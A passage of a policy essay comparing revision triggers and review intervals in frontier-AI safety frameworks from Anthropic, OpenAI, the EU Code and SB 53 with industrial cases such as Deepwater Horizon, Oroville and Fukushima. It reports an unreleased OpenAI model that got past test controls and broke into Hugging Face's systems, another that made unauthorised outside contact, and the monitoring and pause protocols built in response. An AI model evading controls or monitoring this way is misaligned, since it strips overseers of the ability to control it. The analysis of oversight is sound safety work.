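log 4 / log 81 = 0.32 years, or about 3.8 months, at the doubled rate.

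At the normal rate, the old six-month limit would usually come before the compute trigger, so the new reports are no slower. At the doubled rate, the compute trigger would require an assessment after 3.8 months, while a Risk Report could wait six months, when effective compute would have grown ninefold. Faster progress brings the compute trigger forward but doesn't change the deadline for a Risk Report, although Anthropic can choose to publish near the three-month end of its range.

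Version 3.4 partly makes up for this with "off-cycle updates". When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. For a model that it uses only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy still has triggers, but they depend on judgement instead of a multiple of four. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes this determination, not when staff begin using the model, and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

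If no off-cycle update applies, readers could wait about seven months to learn that Anthropic has weakened a safeguard. Since July 2026, a report has had to cover the company's models and activities only up to a "coverage date", which may be 30 days before publication. A change made the day after that date may not be reported until the next report, six months after the current one. Like the cut-off in a nuclear review, the coverage date is there so that authors don't have to keep adding new information until the day they publish.

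### A threshold that is hard to measure

One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic considers it important because this automation alone could speed up progress so much that the other dangers the policy covers develop very quickly. The company has revised the threshold's definition twice since version 3.0, which shows how hard it can be to write a good trigger.

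The February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI abilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These differ because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which AI abilities improve.

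The July revision addressed a subtler case, in which AI makes a large difference but progress does not accelerate. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold last year and does so again this year with AI tools, but would have grown only threefold without those tools because the easy discoveries have run out. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of a process in which each improvement speeds up the next. The current definition requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause.

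A trigger based on a trend is likely to be late, because people need time to tell a trend from a few good months. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise one in time in future. The words "or expect" in the definition reduce this problem by letting the company act on a forecast.

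Anthropic acted on a threshold that it said it had met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to a securities filing of 10 November 2026 quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The document accompanying its newest model, dated a day earlier, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the filing was about where the company's research is going and the earlier document was about a single model.

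METR, an outside organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, had raised the possibility a few days before. It had examined the relevant part of Anthropic's August report, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was late, since METR also had the benefit of several more months, but it does show that informed people can disagree about whether a trigger has been met even when they have seen much of the same evidence.

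Version 3.4 does not oblige Anthropic to reconsider the policy when the threshold is met. UA.News reports that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models, but that would be its own choice. The policy does link the threshold to a set of safeguards and goals, and it requires outside review of a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. But it defines "highly capable" by whether a particular model crosses the threshold, so if Anthropic's finding rests on future models, a literal reading would not yet make the outside review compulsory.

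In an earlier version, from March 2025, Anthropic committed to re-evaluating all the thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards. This was sensible, because a company that has just strengthened its protections has reason to ask which danger comes next. Version 3.4 no longer organises its future plans around sets of required safeguards and has no equivalent trigger.

### Several documents, each with its own rules

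Anthropic keeps its goals for better safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can change without revising the policy. In April 2026, having launched some ambitious security research projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company reported completing this goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap 13 days later.

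Success prompted both of these revisions, an unusual trigger among those described so far. Missed goals are harder to handle. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it cannot achieve it, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company also says explicitly that the goals are not hard commitments. GovAI also points out that part of the company's response to the automated research threshold is to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. Changing those goals would also change that response. The policy requires board approval for changes to the policy itself but does not specify who must approve changes to the Roadmap.

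Anthropic's policy leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks", so California's yearly review may apply to a different document from the one that most people discuss. A legal duty to review the compliance framework doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the main policy. Anthropic says it separated them to keep the policy focused on the most severe risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic was the first company to create such an alternative framework. Calvin considers it weaker than the main policy, with no binding requirements for models that the company uses only internally.

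The table compares the main documents, using version 3.4 of the policy.

| Document | Maximum interval | What brings a review or update forward | Who decides | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the EU Code | 12 months | Grounds to believe that the framework has been or will be materially undermined | The company, by its own stated process | Full text to the AI Office, with a published summary where necessary |
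| Model report under the EU Code | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined | The company | Full report to the AI Office |
| Framework under SB 53 | 1 year | Criteria that the company chooses | The company | New text and justification, within 30 days of a material change |
| Anthropic's policy | None stated | None stated | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | New text by its effective date, with a changelog |
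| Anthropic's Risk Report | 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery of a riskier internal one (separate analysis) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Redacted report |
| Anthropic's Roadmap | None stated | A completed goal | Not stated | Redacted goals and updates |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees that helps oversee Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

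The policy has the strictest approval rule in the table but sets no deadline for its own review. The Risk Reports partly make up for this. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the two revised thresholds. Someone who has to explain every few months how the company applied a definition will probably notice when the definition doesn't work. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed the policy, not whether the policy is still adequate.

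The EU Code reduces this difference among the companies that have signed it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all agreed to an assessment at least every 12 months and to the same general triggers, whatever their own documents contain. Meta has not signed the Code.

### Industrial triggers with and without an AI counterpart

Most groups of triggers in the industrial rules have some equivalent in the EU Code or Anthropic's policy, though some match more closely than others.

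| Industrial trigger | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| A change to the plant or its contents | A change to a model's training, tools or use |
| A larger worst-case scenario | A model that reaches a higher risk tier or capability threshold |
| New outside knowledge about the hazard | Better test methods, or signs that earlier tests were misleading |
| An accident or near miss | A serious incident or near miss, including one with another company's similar model |
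| A change to the public plan for the area | Very little, though Anthropic makes some commitments that depend on competitors' safeguards |
| A fall in response capacity | Safeguards that become less effective |

The last row is only a partial match. The offshore trigger covers a loss of people or equipment, and AI developers also depend on people and equipment. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 suspicious conversations a day and its staff can check 12,000. If the model becomes popular and the software flags 20,000 a day, but the company hires nobody, 8,000 conversations go unchecked each day even though the model and the written safeguards haven't changed.

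Under the EU Code, this would probably count as a safeguard becoming less effective, if someone noticed it and considered it material. Anthropic's policy requires the company either to keep its practices in line with what the last Risk Report described or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. Neither rule lists staff numbers or workload as something to monitor, and neither sets a deadline like the offshore operator's 15 days.

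One reason may be that these frameworks deal mainly with preventing accidents, whereas a spill plan assumes that one has already begun. But prevention also takes staff time, which a company can easily count. A developer could commit to reviewing its plan whenever its staff checked fewer than, say, 95 per cent of flagged conversations within a day. This trigger would be much easier to apply than one based on the rate of AI progress.

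### Proposals that go further

Ziosi regards SB 53 as a first step. The Carnegie report argues that California needs more organisations able to evaluate AI systems, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The first two would help with revision, because an official who hears about incidents across the industry can notice that a framework is out of date even when the company has not. But that knowledge could trigger a review only if the official also had the power to order one, as BSEE does for spill plans.

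Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require an assessment earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators based inside the companies. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, a developer would have to assess the risks before it began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. This is close to Britain's rule for offshore installations, under which a material change has to wait until the regulator accepts the revised safety case. Amodei's proposal would also settle what happens between submission and decision, because training could not begin if the regulator blocked it.

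Anthropic raised its safety and security requirements for training its next generation of models and postponed that training from November to January. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. A company can therefore tighten its plans without a deadline or a trigger, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do so.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI had paused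 training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

One of the measures that OpenAI suggests for setting common benchmarks is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces that actually come next, its perplexity is

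exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity takes little computation and developers could track it throughout training, so a perplexity threshold avoids much of the delay and argument that come with a threshold such as "significantly more capable".

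A limit based on perplexity alone could miss dangerous gains in ability, because perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do if one has had more training in using tools or has more computing power to work through each problem. The trigger for chemical plants has a similar gap, since it misses new houses built inside the danger zone. Companies would also have to agree on the test text and on how to divide it into pieces, because both affect the result. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, provided that a worrying result on any of them was enough to stop work.

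According to Anews, the limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. Both are reasons to raise a limit. An industrial trigger usually works the other way, by forcing the operator to act when the plan no longer covers the danger. A system of limits would also need that kind of trigger, such as a rule that lowers a limit if researchers find that a monitoring method it depends on can be fooled.

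## How reviews and triggers have failed in practice

BP revised its oil-spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico less than ten months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, so no review was overdue. The first page of BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) gives the revision date as 30 June 2009 and the next review date as 30 June 2011, which fits the two-year interval in the offshore rule. The federal government approved the plan before BP drilled the well.

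After the blowout, reporters and campaigners read BP's Gulf oil spill response plan. It named as a national wildlife expert a professor who had died in 2005, according to an Associated Press analysis quoted in *Don’t Try Contacting BP’s Wildlife Expert* (Harper's, 2010). If his name was already in the plan when he died and BP kept to its review schedule, at least one earlier review must also have missed the error. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* adds that the plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals, none of which live near the Gulf. The plan also gave dead telephone numbers for the offices that deal with stranded marine mammals.

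The walruses are the plan's best-known mistake but probably its least important, since they would not have slowed the response to a spill. The wrong telephone numbers could have caused real delay. The most serious charge came from a campaign group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which said in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the plan contained nothing on how to cope with a deep-water blowout, and suggested that no regulator had seriously read it. Mother Jones (2010) drew much the same conclusion. Neither could know what the officials had done. An official could have gone through every page and still approved the plan, if the task was to check that each required section was there.

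The 15-day triggers cover spill contractors but not wildlife experts, so they would not have caught these errors. The scheduled review and the approval were the only checks, and both require a lot of reading. At three minutes a page, one careful reading of the 582-page plan takes 29 hours. A regulator that received 50 such plans a year would need about 1,450 hours to read them, most of one person's working year, plus time to call the phone numbers listed.

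### A deficient plan on the Kalamazoo River

On 25 July 2010, three months after the BP blowout, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Runk (2012), in *NTSB*, reports that about 843,000 gallons of heavy crude reached the Kalamazoo River and a creek, and that the spill was then the most expensive onshore oil spill in US history.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents, adopted its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), two years after the rupture. It found that Enbridge had made the damage worse by failing to ensure that it had well-trained responders with sufficient resources. It also blamed PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, for giving operators too little guidance on response planning and for limited oversight that "led to the approval of a deficient facility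 response plan". According to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*, the board thought a cursory review of the plan had added to the size of the accident.

This is stronger evidence than the BP case against approving plans on paper, because the deficiency was in the response itself. A reviewer can see from the text whether an operator has named a contractor, but somebody has to visit the contractor's crews or call them out to find out whether they are well trained and have the right equipment.

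Enbridge also had a warning that did not depend on any schedule. According to Runk, investigators said the company had known for five years that cracks were forming in the pipe but had not dug it up, although doing so might have prevented the rupture. The cracks made a spill more likely but did not increase the size of the largest possible spill, so they would not have set off a trigger tied only to the size of the worst case.

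### Repeated inspections at Oroville Dam

Engineers had inspected Oroville Dam in California many times before the concrete chute of its main spillway began to break up on 7 February 2017, while the operator was releasing water to make room for winter runoff. Water later flowed over the emergency spillway, and officials ordered an evacuation. Infrastructure USA's *Oroville Dam Spillway Incident* (2018) reproduces the investigators' explanation that water entered cracks and joints in the chute and pushed up on the slab from below until the force was greater than the slab could resist.

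Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) staff inspected the dam every year, and an independent board of consultants assessed it more fully every five years, in what is known as a Part 12D review. The state also had its own inspectors. The California Department of Water Resources, which owns the dam, says in *FERC Inspection Reports* that every Part 12D report found the project suitable for continued operation. In *DSOD Inspection Reports*, it says that in 2016, a year before the failure, an association of dam safety officials called California's programme the best in the country.

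The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found no single root cause. It described weaknesses dating from the dam's design and construction, including poor rock under the chute, and said the owner, the regulators and the wider industry had failed to recognise them. The team's leader, John France, said the evidence was "all there in the files", according to Pearce, a reporter for the Daily Caller News Foundation. Pearce also reports that the team thought more frequent physical inspections would probably not have uncovered the problem.

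That judgement counts against trying to fix a weak review by repeating it more often. Suppose each review has an even chance of finding a given weakness. If the reviews are independent, the chance that five in a row will miss it is 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose instead that half of all weaknesses are visible to every inspector and the other half to none. A weakness still has an even chance of being found at the first review, but the next four reviews find nothing new, so half of the weaknesses remain after all five.

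The owner's description of the five-yearly process suggests one way reviews can miss a failure. The consultants looked for conditions described in a "potential failure mode analysis", a list of ways the dam might fail, and could easily miss a failure that was not on the list. An after-action panel report, FERC (2018), examined the annual inspections, the five-yearly reports and the failure mode sessions held between 2004 and 2014, and suggested improvements to the reports and the sessions.

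A trigger based on spillway flow would not have helped either. KQED reports that the flow on 7 February was far below both the design capacity and some past releases. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Final Verdict On Oroville Dam* quotes the forensic team as saying that the failure, "although inevitable, was unexpected".

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a number that should have led it to reconsider the safety plan for its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO had set the plant's design-basis tsunami, the highest wave its defences had to withstand, at 5.4 to 6.1 metres. Then, in 2002, a Japanese government body for earthquake research said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off a long stretch of coast that included Fukushima.

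In 2006 the regulator revised its seismic guide to cover tsunamis and told operators to check their existing plants against it, an exercise known as a back-check. In March 2008 TEPCO submitted an interim report that left tsunamis for the final one, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. Later that year TEPCO made a preliminary calculation based on the 2002 opinion. Japan Press Weekly (2011) reported that the result was waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres, while the plant was prepared for no more than 5.7 metres.

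TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the tsunami model and did not raise the design basis for Fukushima Daiichi. It gave the regulator its tsunami estimates on 7 March 2011 and planned to present a new assessment that October. On 11 March, a tsunami of about 14 metres struck the plant.

A TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the calculation was a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". Engineers had modelled an 1896 earthquake from another part of the coast as if it had occurred off Fukushima, where no comparable tsunami was on record. If operators had to rebuild their sea walls after every alarming trial calculation, engineers might stop doing such calculations.

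Besides building a wall or waiting, TEPCO could have told the regulator in 2008 that it had a provisional figure of up to 15.7 metres and did not yet trust it. The regulator could then have asked for interim protection while the engineers argued about the model. A duty to report a result is much easier to meet than a duty to revise the design, so the threshold for reporting can be lower.

Fukushima is usually cited as an example of an ignored warning, but it also shows how an unfinished review can delay the response to one. The 2006 order triggered a review, but TEPCO's own timeline shows that the company left the tsunami question to a final report, which it had not completed almost three years later. *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)*, a Greenpeace report on the lessons of Fukushima, quotes a post-accident IAEA mission, which found that the 2006 guidance contained no "concrete criteria or methodology" for re-evaluating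 tsunami hazards and that the regulator had not reviewed TEPCO's voluntary re-evaluation of 2002. TEPCO therefore had no numerical threshold that obliged it to act and could treat its own doubts about the result as a reason to wait.

### The trailers at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The CSB found that all the deaths occurred in or around nine contractor trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to a unit that held large quantities of flammable hydrocarbons.

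Placing a trailer next to a process unit should trigger a management of change review, and BP did start the procedure for one trailer. Contractors installed the double-wide trailer on 1 September 2004, but a team did not review the hazards until 6 October, five weeks later. People moved in around the beginning of November without final approval to use it. BP later brought in several more trailers for a maintenance shutdown and did not start the procedure for any of them.

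A temporary hazard like this requires a review of the change itself, and a scheduled review would have been a poor substitute. The first trailer arrived in September, was due to leave after a spring shutdown, and stood there for less than seven months before the explosion. If the five-yearly hazard analysis was equally likely to fall at any time, the chance that it would fall in those months was about 11 per cent.

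Following the procedure might not have been enough, either. A CSB investigator told Reliable Plant that the industry's siting guidelines had not predicted the damage, so an engineer could have followed them and still approved a dangerous location. The blast destroyed 13 trailers and damaged 27 others, some nearly 1,000 feet away. CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute for new guidance that October, and the industry has since changed its practice. Finding this flaw was a job for scheduled review or outside research, since a single refinery was unlikely to learn from its own experience with trailers that the guidelines were wrong.

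BP's own investigation found that the refinery had no adequate early warning of problems and no independent way to see that standards were slipping, according to EHS Today's *BP*. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that CSB also faulted OSHA for failing to enforce its process safety rule at refineries such as this one. OSHA was concentrating on workplaces with high injury rates, which helps prevent falls and cuts but is a poor way to find a plant that may explode once in 30 years.

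### OpenAI's framework in 2026

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got past the controls on a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

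OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It therefore chose which models to monitor by estimating how dangerous they were. If such an estimate is too low, the company misses the observations that would have corrected it. All capability-based triggers have this weakness to some degree, which is a good reason to monitor some models that seem harmless.

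The framework then in force was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It contained a review schedule and something close to a trigger for revision. OpenAI said it would review the framework, and potentially update it, at least once a year, so a review was due by 15 April 2026. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds.

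The framework had already described the kind of danger that materialised. It said that a model able to get round sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track all its other risks. But for a model at the lower threshold, High, it required safeguards against such behaviour only before "large-scale internal deployment", so a research model under test could fall outside the requirement. OpenAI could also apply the framework to a model during development if its forecasts suggested a severe risk, but that again depended on OpenAI not underestimating the model.

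On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for the hacking abilities of a separate model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model as Critical but still linked to the 2025 framework.

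The update that OpenAI had expected to make first was therefore late, at least as a published document. Only 25 days passed between the preliminary finding and the designation. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version by late November, more than three months after it announced the rewrite. If a framework takes that long to revise, 25 days' warning is far too short, and the trigger should have been a forecast or a lower score.

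It is less clear whether OpenAI broke a rule. "We expect" is weaker than a promise. The framework also required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused a good deal of work on Astra but let some training continue under stricter security. It could argue that it had specified the safeguards in its August and September posts, since the framework does not require them to appear in the framework itself.

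The annual review is harder to judge from outside, because the framework does not require OpenAI to announce a review that leaves the text unchanged. An offshore operator has to send its regulator a letter after such a review. OpenAI may have reviewed the text by April and found nothing to change. If it did review the text, it published no revision before the breach. In May, when it published a second document for its legal duties in California and the EU, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

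OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's duties under the EU Code, where a serious incident can be grounds for an early assessment. A review of one OpenAI document need not include the other, as with Anthropic's separate compliance frameworks.

OpenAI had reasons for the rewrite besides the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and that it also cited Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its research. The company has an interest in appearing to plan ahead, but Astra alone would have given it a reason to revise. Who was available to do the work is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says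 that the team remains.

OpenAI changed its practices much faster than its framework. It now requires monitoring whenever models above a set capability are trained or evaluated with tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This trigger is well designed because uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas at Fukushima it was the reason for carrying on.

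A smaller incident in September tested the new arrangements. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that the monitoring system flagged a model's unauthorised contact with an outside service within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. The incident led to OpenAI's September pause, which lasted until 1 October. The company has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but it does not shorten the time people take to give that instruction.

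OpenAI described its current practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Those reviews come at useful times, but they don't examine the framework's thresholds.

### What accident investigations leave out

We can't tell from these cases whether a scheduled review or a trigger is more likely to miss a change, because investigators study accidents, which happen only after the checks have failed. They don't write reports about checks that worked, such as when a reviewer corrects a dead telephone number or an engineer moves a trailer.

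Counting failures could even make the more reliable check look worse. Suppose that triggers cover 900 serious changes in an industry and catch 95 per cent of them, while scheduled reviews are the only check on another 100 and catch 70 per cent. The triggers miss 45 changes and the reviews miss 30. If each missed change is equally likely to cause an accident, investigators will trace three in five accidents to a failed trigger, although reviews miss changes at six times the rate that triggers do.

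Hindsight is another difficulty. The Oroville evidence was on file among decades of other records, and the important documents were easier to identify after the spillway broke. There also seems to be no controlled comparison of similar sites that followed different revision rules, with a record of what each rule missed.

The cases support a narrower claim, that shorter review intervals would have done little in any of them unless the reviewers had also worked differently. BP's plan was less than a year old, TEPCO had its estimate almost three years before the tsunami, and more frequent inspections would probably not have saved the Oroville spillway. The two main trigger cases went wrong after someone had recognised the change, because TEPCO could postpone its decision and BP let people into the trailer without making one. That is some reason to spend less effort adding triggers to a list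 and more effort deciding what must happen by default when one applies.

### Remedies

One proposal is to let regulators declare that a plan needs revising. PHMSA did this after the Marshall spill. The U.S. Department of Transportation says that Enbridge, under a consent order, reviewed and significantly improved its response plans, including the one for its pipelines under the Straits of Mackinac. That order came after the damage, but the Japanese regulator's 2006 instruction shows that an earlier order can fail too. That instruction would have been stronger with a deadline for the tsunami assessment and a rule for provisional results, such as a duty to report any calculation above the design basis within 30 days. Regulators also have to know that something is wrong, and at Oroville they had missed the same weakness as the owner.

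Unannounced exercises would improve emergency plans the most. If 20 per cent of the contacts in a plan are out of date, an inspector who calls ten of them at random has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The calls take an hour, whereas reading the plan takes 29. A surprise call-out of the responders might have shown the weakness in Enbridge's arrangements, and unlike a scheduled drill, it would have given the company no time to prepare. But an exercise tests only the scenario its organisers choose, so a crew at Fukushima that practised for a six-metre wave would have learned little about a 14-metre one.

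Before the breach, OpenAI's 2025 framework had "deprioritized" drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. The company now has its strongest models try to break out of its research environments, 日本時事新聞 reports. This tests barriers well, but it does not show how quickly people respond when one fails. An unannounced drill could have revealed the slow decision in September at no risk.

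Oroville is a warning against relying on outside reviewers just because they are outsiders, since independent consultants had assessed the dam every five years. The remedy was to change how the consultants worked. For the next review, they took part in workshops for a formal risk analysis, in which engineers work through how the structures could fail, and used the results as a major input to their assessment. California Department of Water Resources (2021) reports that they concluded the dam was safe and reliable. Earlier reviews had been similarly reassuring, but on weaker grounds.

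For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and reports that they will have access to material including unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. This at least addresses the problem at Oroville, where evidence sat unread in the files.

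The assessors' access to people is narrower. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, quotes a safety researcher who objects that none of the assessors can read internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

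*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, describes the terms that also govern what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The blogger welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The programme is also limited because the assessors study particular claims about models and safeguards, and none of them seems to be responsible for deciding whether the framework needs revising.

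Staff can report information that reviewers are not allowed to see. Somebody at TEPCO knew about the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate in 2008, and a protected way to report it to the regulator could have revealed it years earlier. At Texas City, anyone walking past could see that people were using the trailer, but a warning would have been useful only if that person also knew that nobody had approved its use. Requiring approvals to be posted on trailer doors would have been a simple way to let more people notice that one was missing and raise the alarm.

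OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the policy or how the company carries it out. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under OpenAI's newer disclosure policy, any employee can also nominate an incident for publication, and an internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The company's leadership appoints that group, so an employee with a complaint about the leadership might reasonably prefer to report it outside the company. Employee reports would also do more to prompt revision if they triggered a deadline, for example by requiring OpenAI to decide within 30 days whether the framework is still adequate and give its board the reasons. But staff can only report problems that someone has noticed, and it seems that nobody had noticed the problem at Oroville.

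## How long the interval can be when the hazard changes quickly

Shortening the interval between reviews reduces the time that a plan stays wrong, but every review takes money and staff, and at some point the next one costs more than it saves. Suppose that a review costs c, that significant changes arrive at an average rate of r a month, and that each one costs h for every month it goes unaddressed. An operator that reviews its plan every T months spends c/T a month on reviews. Each change waits T/2 months on average, so unaddressed changes cost rhT/2 a month, and the total is

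c/T + rhT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(rh)).

If a site's reviews cost $36,000 each, a significant change happens every four months on average (r = 0.25), and each unaddressed change costs $2,000 a month, the best interval is √(72,000/500) = 12 months. The total cost is then $6,000 a month, half of it for reviews. If changes come four times as often, the best interval only halves, to √(72,000/2,000) = 6 months, because reviewing more often also costs more.

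Small errors in the interval add little to the cost. If the site kept its 12-month interval after the fourfold rise, it would pay $15,000 a month instead of the minimum of $12,000. A five-year interval, ten times too long, would cost about five times the minimum.

The rate r should count only changes that have to wait for a scheduled review. If triggers promptly catch three-quarters of all changes, r falls by three-quarters and the best interval doubles. At the faster-changing site, the interval would go from six months back to 12.

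### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a steady monthly cost, but a catastrophe is a single large loss. An analyst can convert that loss into a monthly cost by multiplying it by its monthly probability. If each unaddressed change brings a one in 10,000 chance per month of an accident costing $10 billion, h is $1 million and the best interval at the original site is about 16 days. If the chance is one in a million, the best interval is 5.4 months. Usually nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so the formula can't determine the interval for a very rare accident. Averaging the loss over time is also inappropriate when an accident kills thousands of people, because later years without accidents don't make up for those deaths.

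A shorter interval can also delay the discovery of changes if it makes reviews hurried. Suppose a site halves its interval from 12 months to six without hiring anyone, and its reviewers now find only 60 per cent of the outstanding changes each time. They then take seven months on average to find a change, compared with six under a thorough annual review. The shorter interval helps only if each review finds more than two-thirds of the outstanding changes.

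Changes may also happen close together, in which case a trigger works better than any fixed interval. If a company replaces its equipment, its contractor and half its staff in one month, a single review the following month covers all three changes. A scheduled review 11 months later takes the same amount of work but leaves the plan badly wrong in the meantime.

### Two regulators that lengthened the interval

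In 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) required American hospitals, clinics and other providers to plan for disasters and review their plans every year. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency* (2019) changed the review to every two years for most providers but kept it yearly for long-term care facilities, such as nursing homes.

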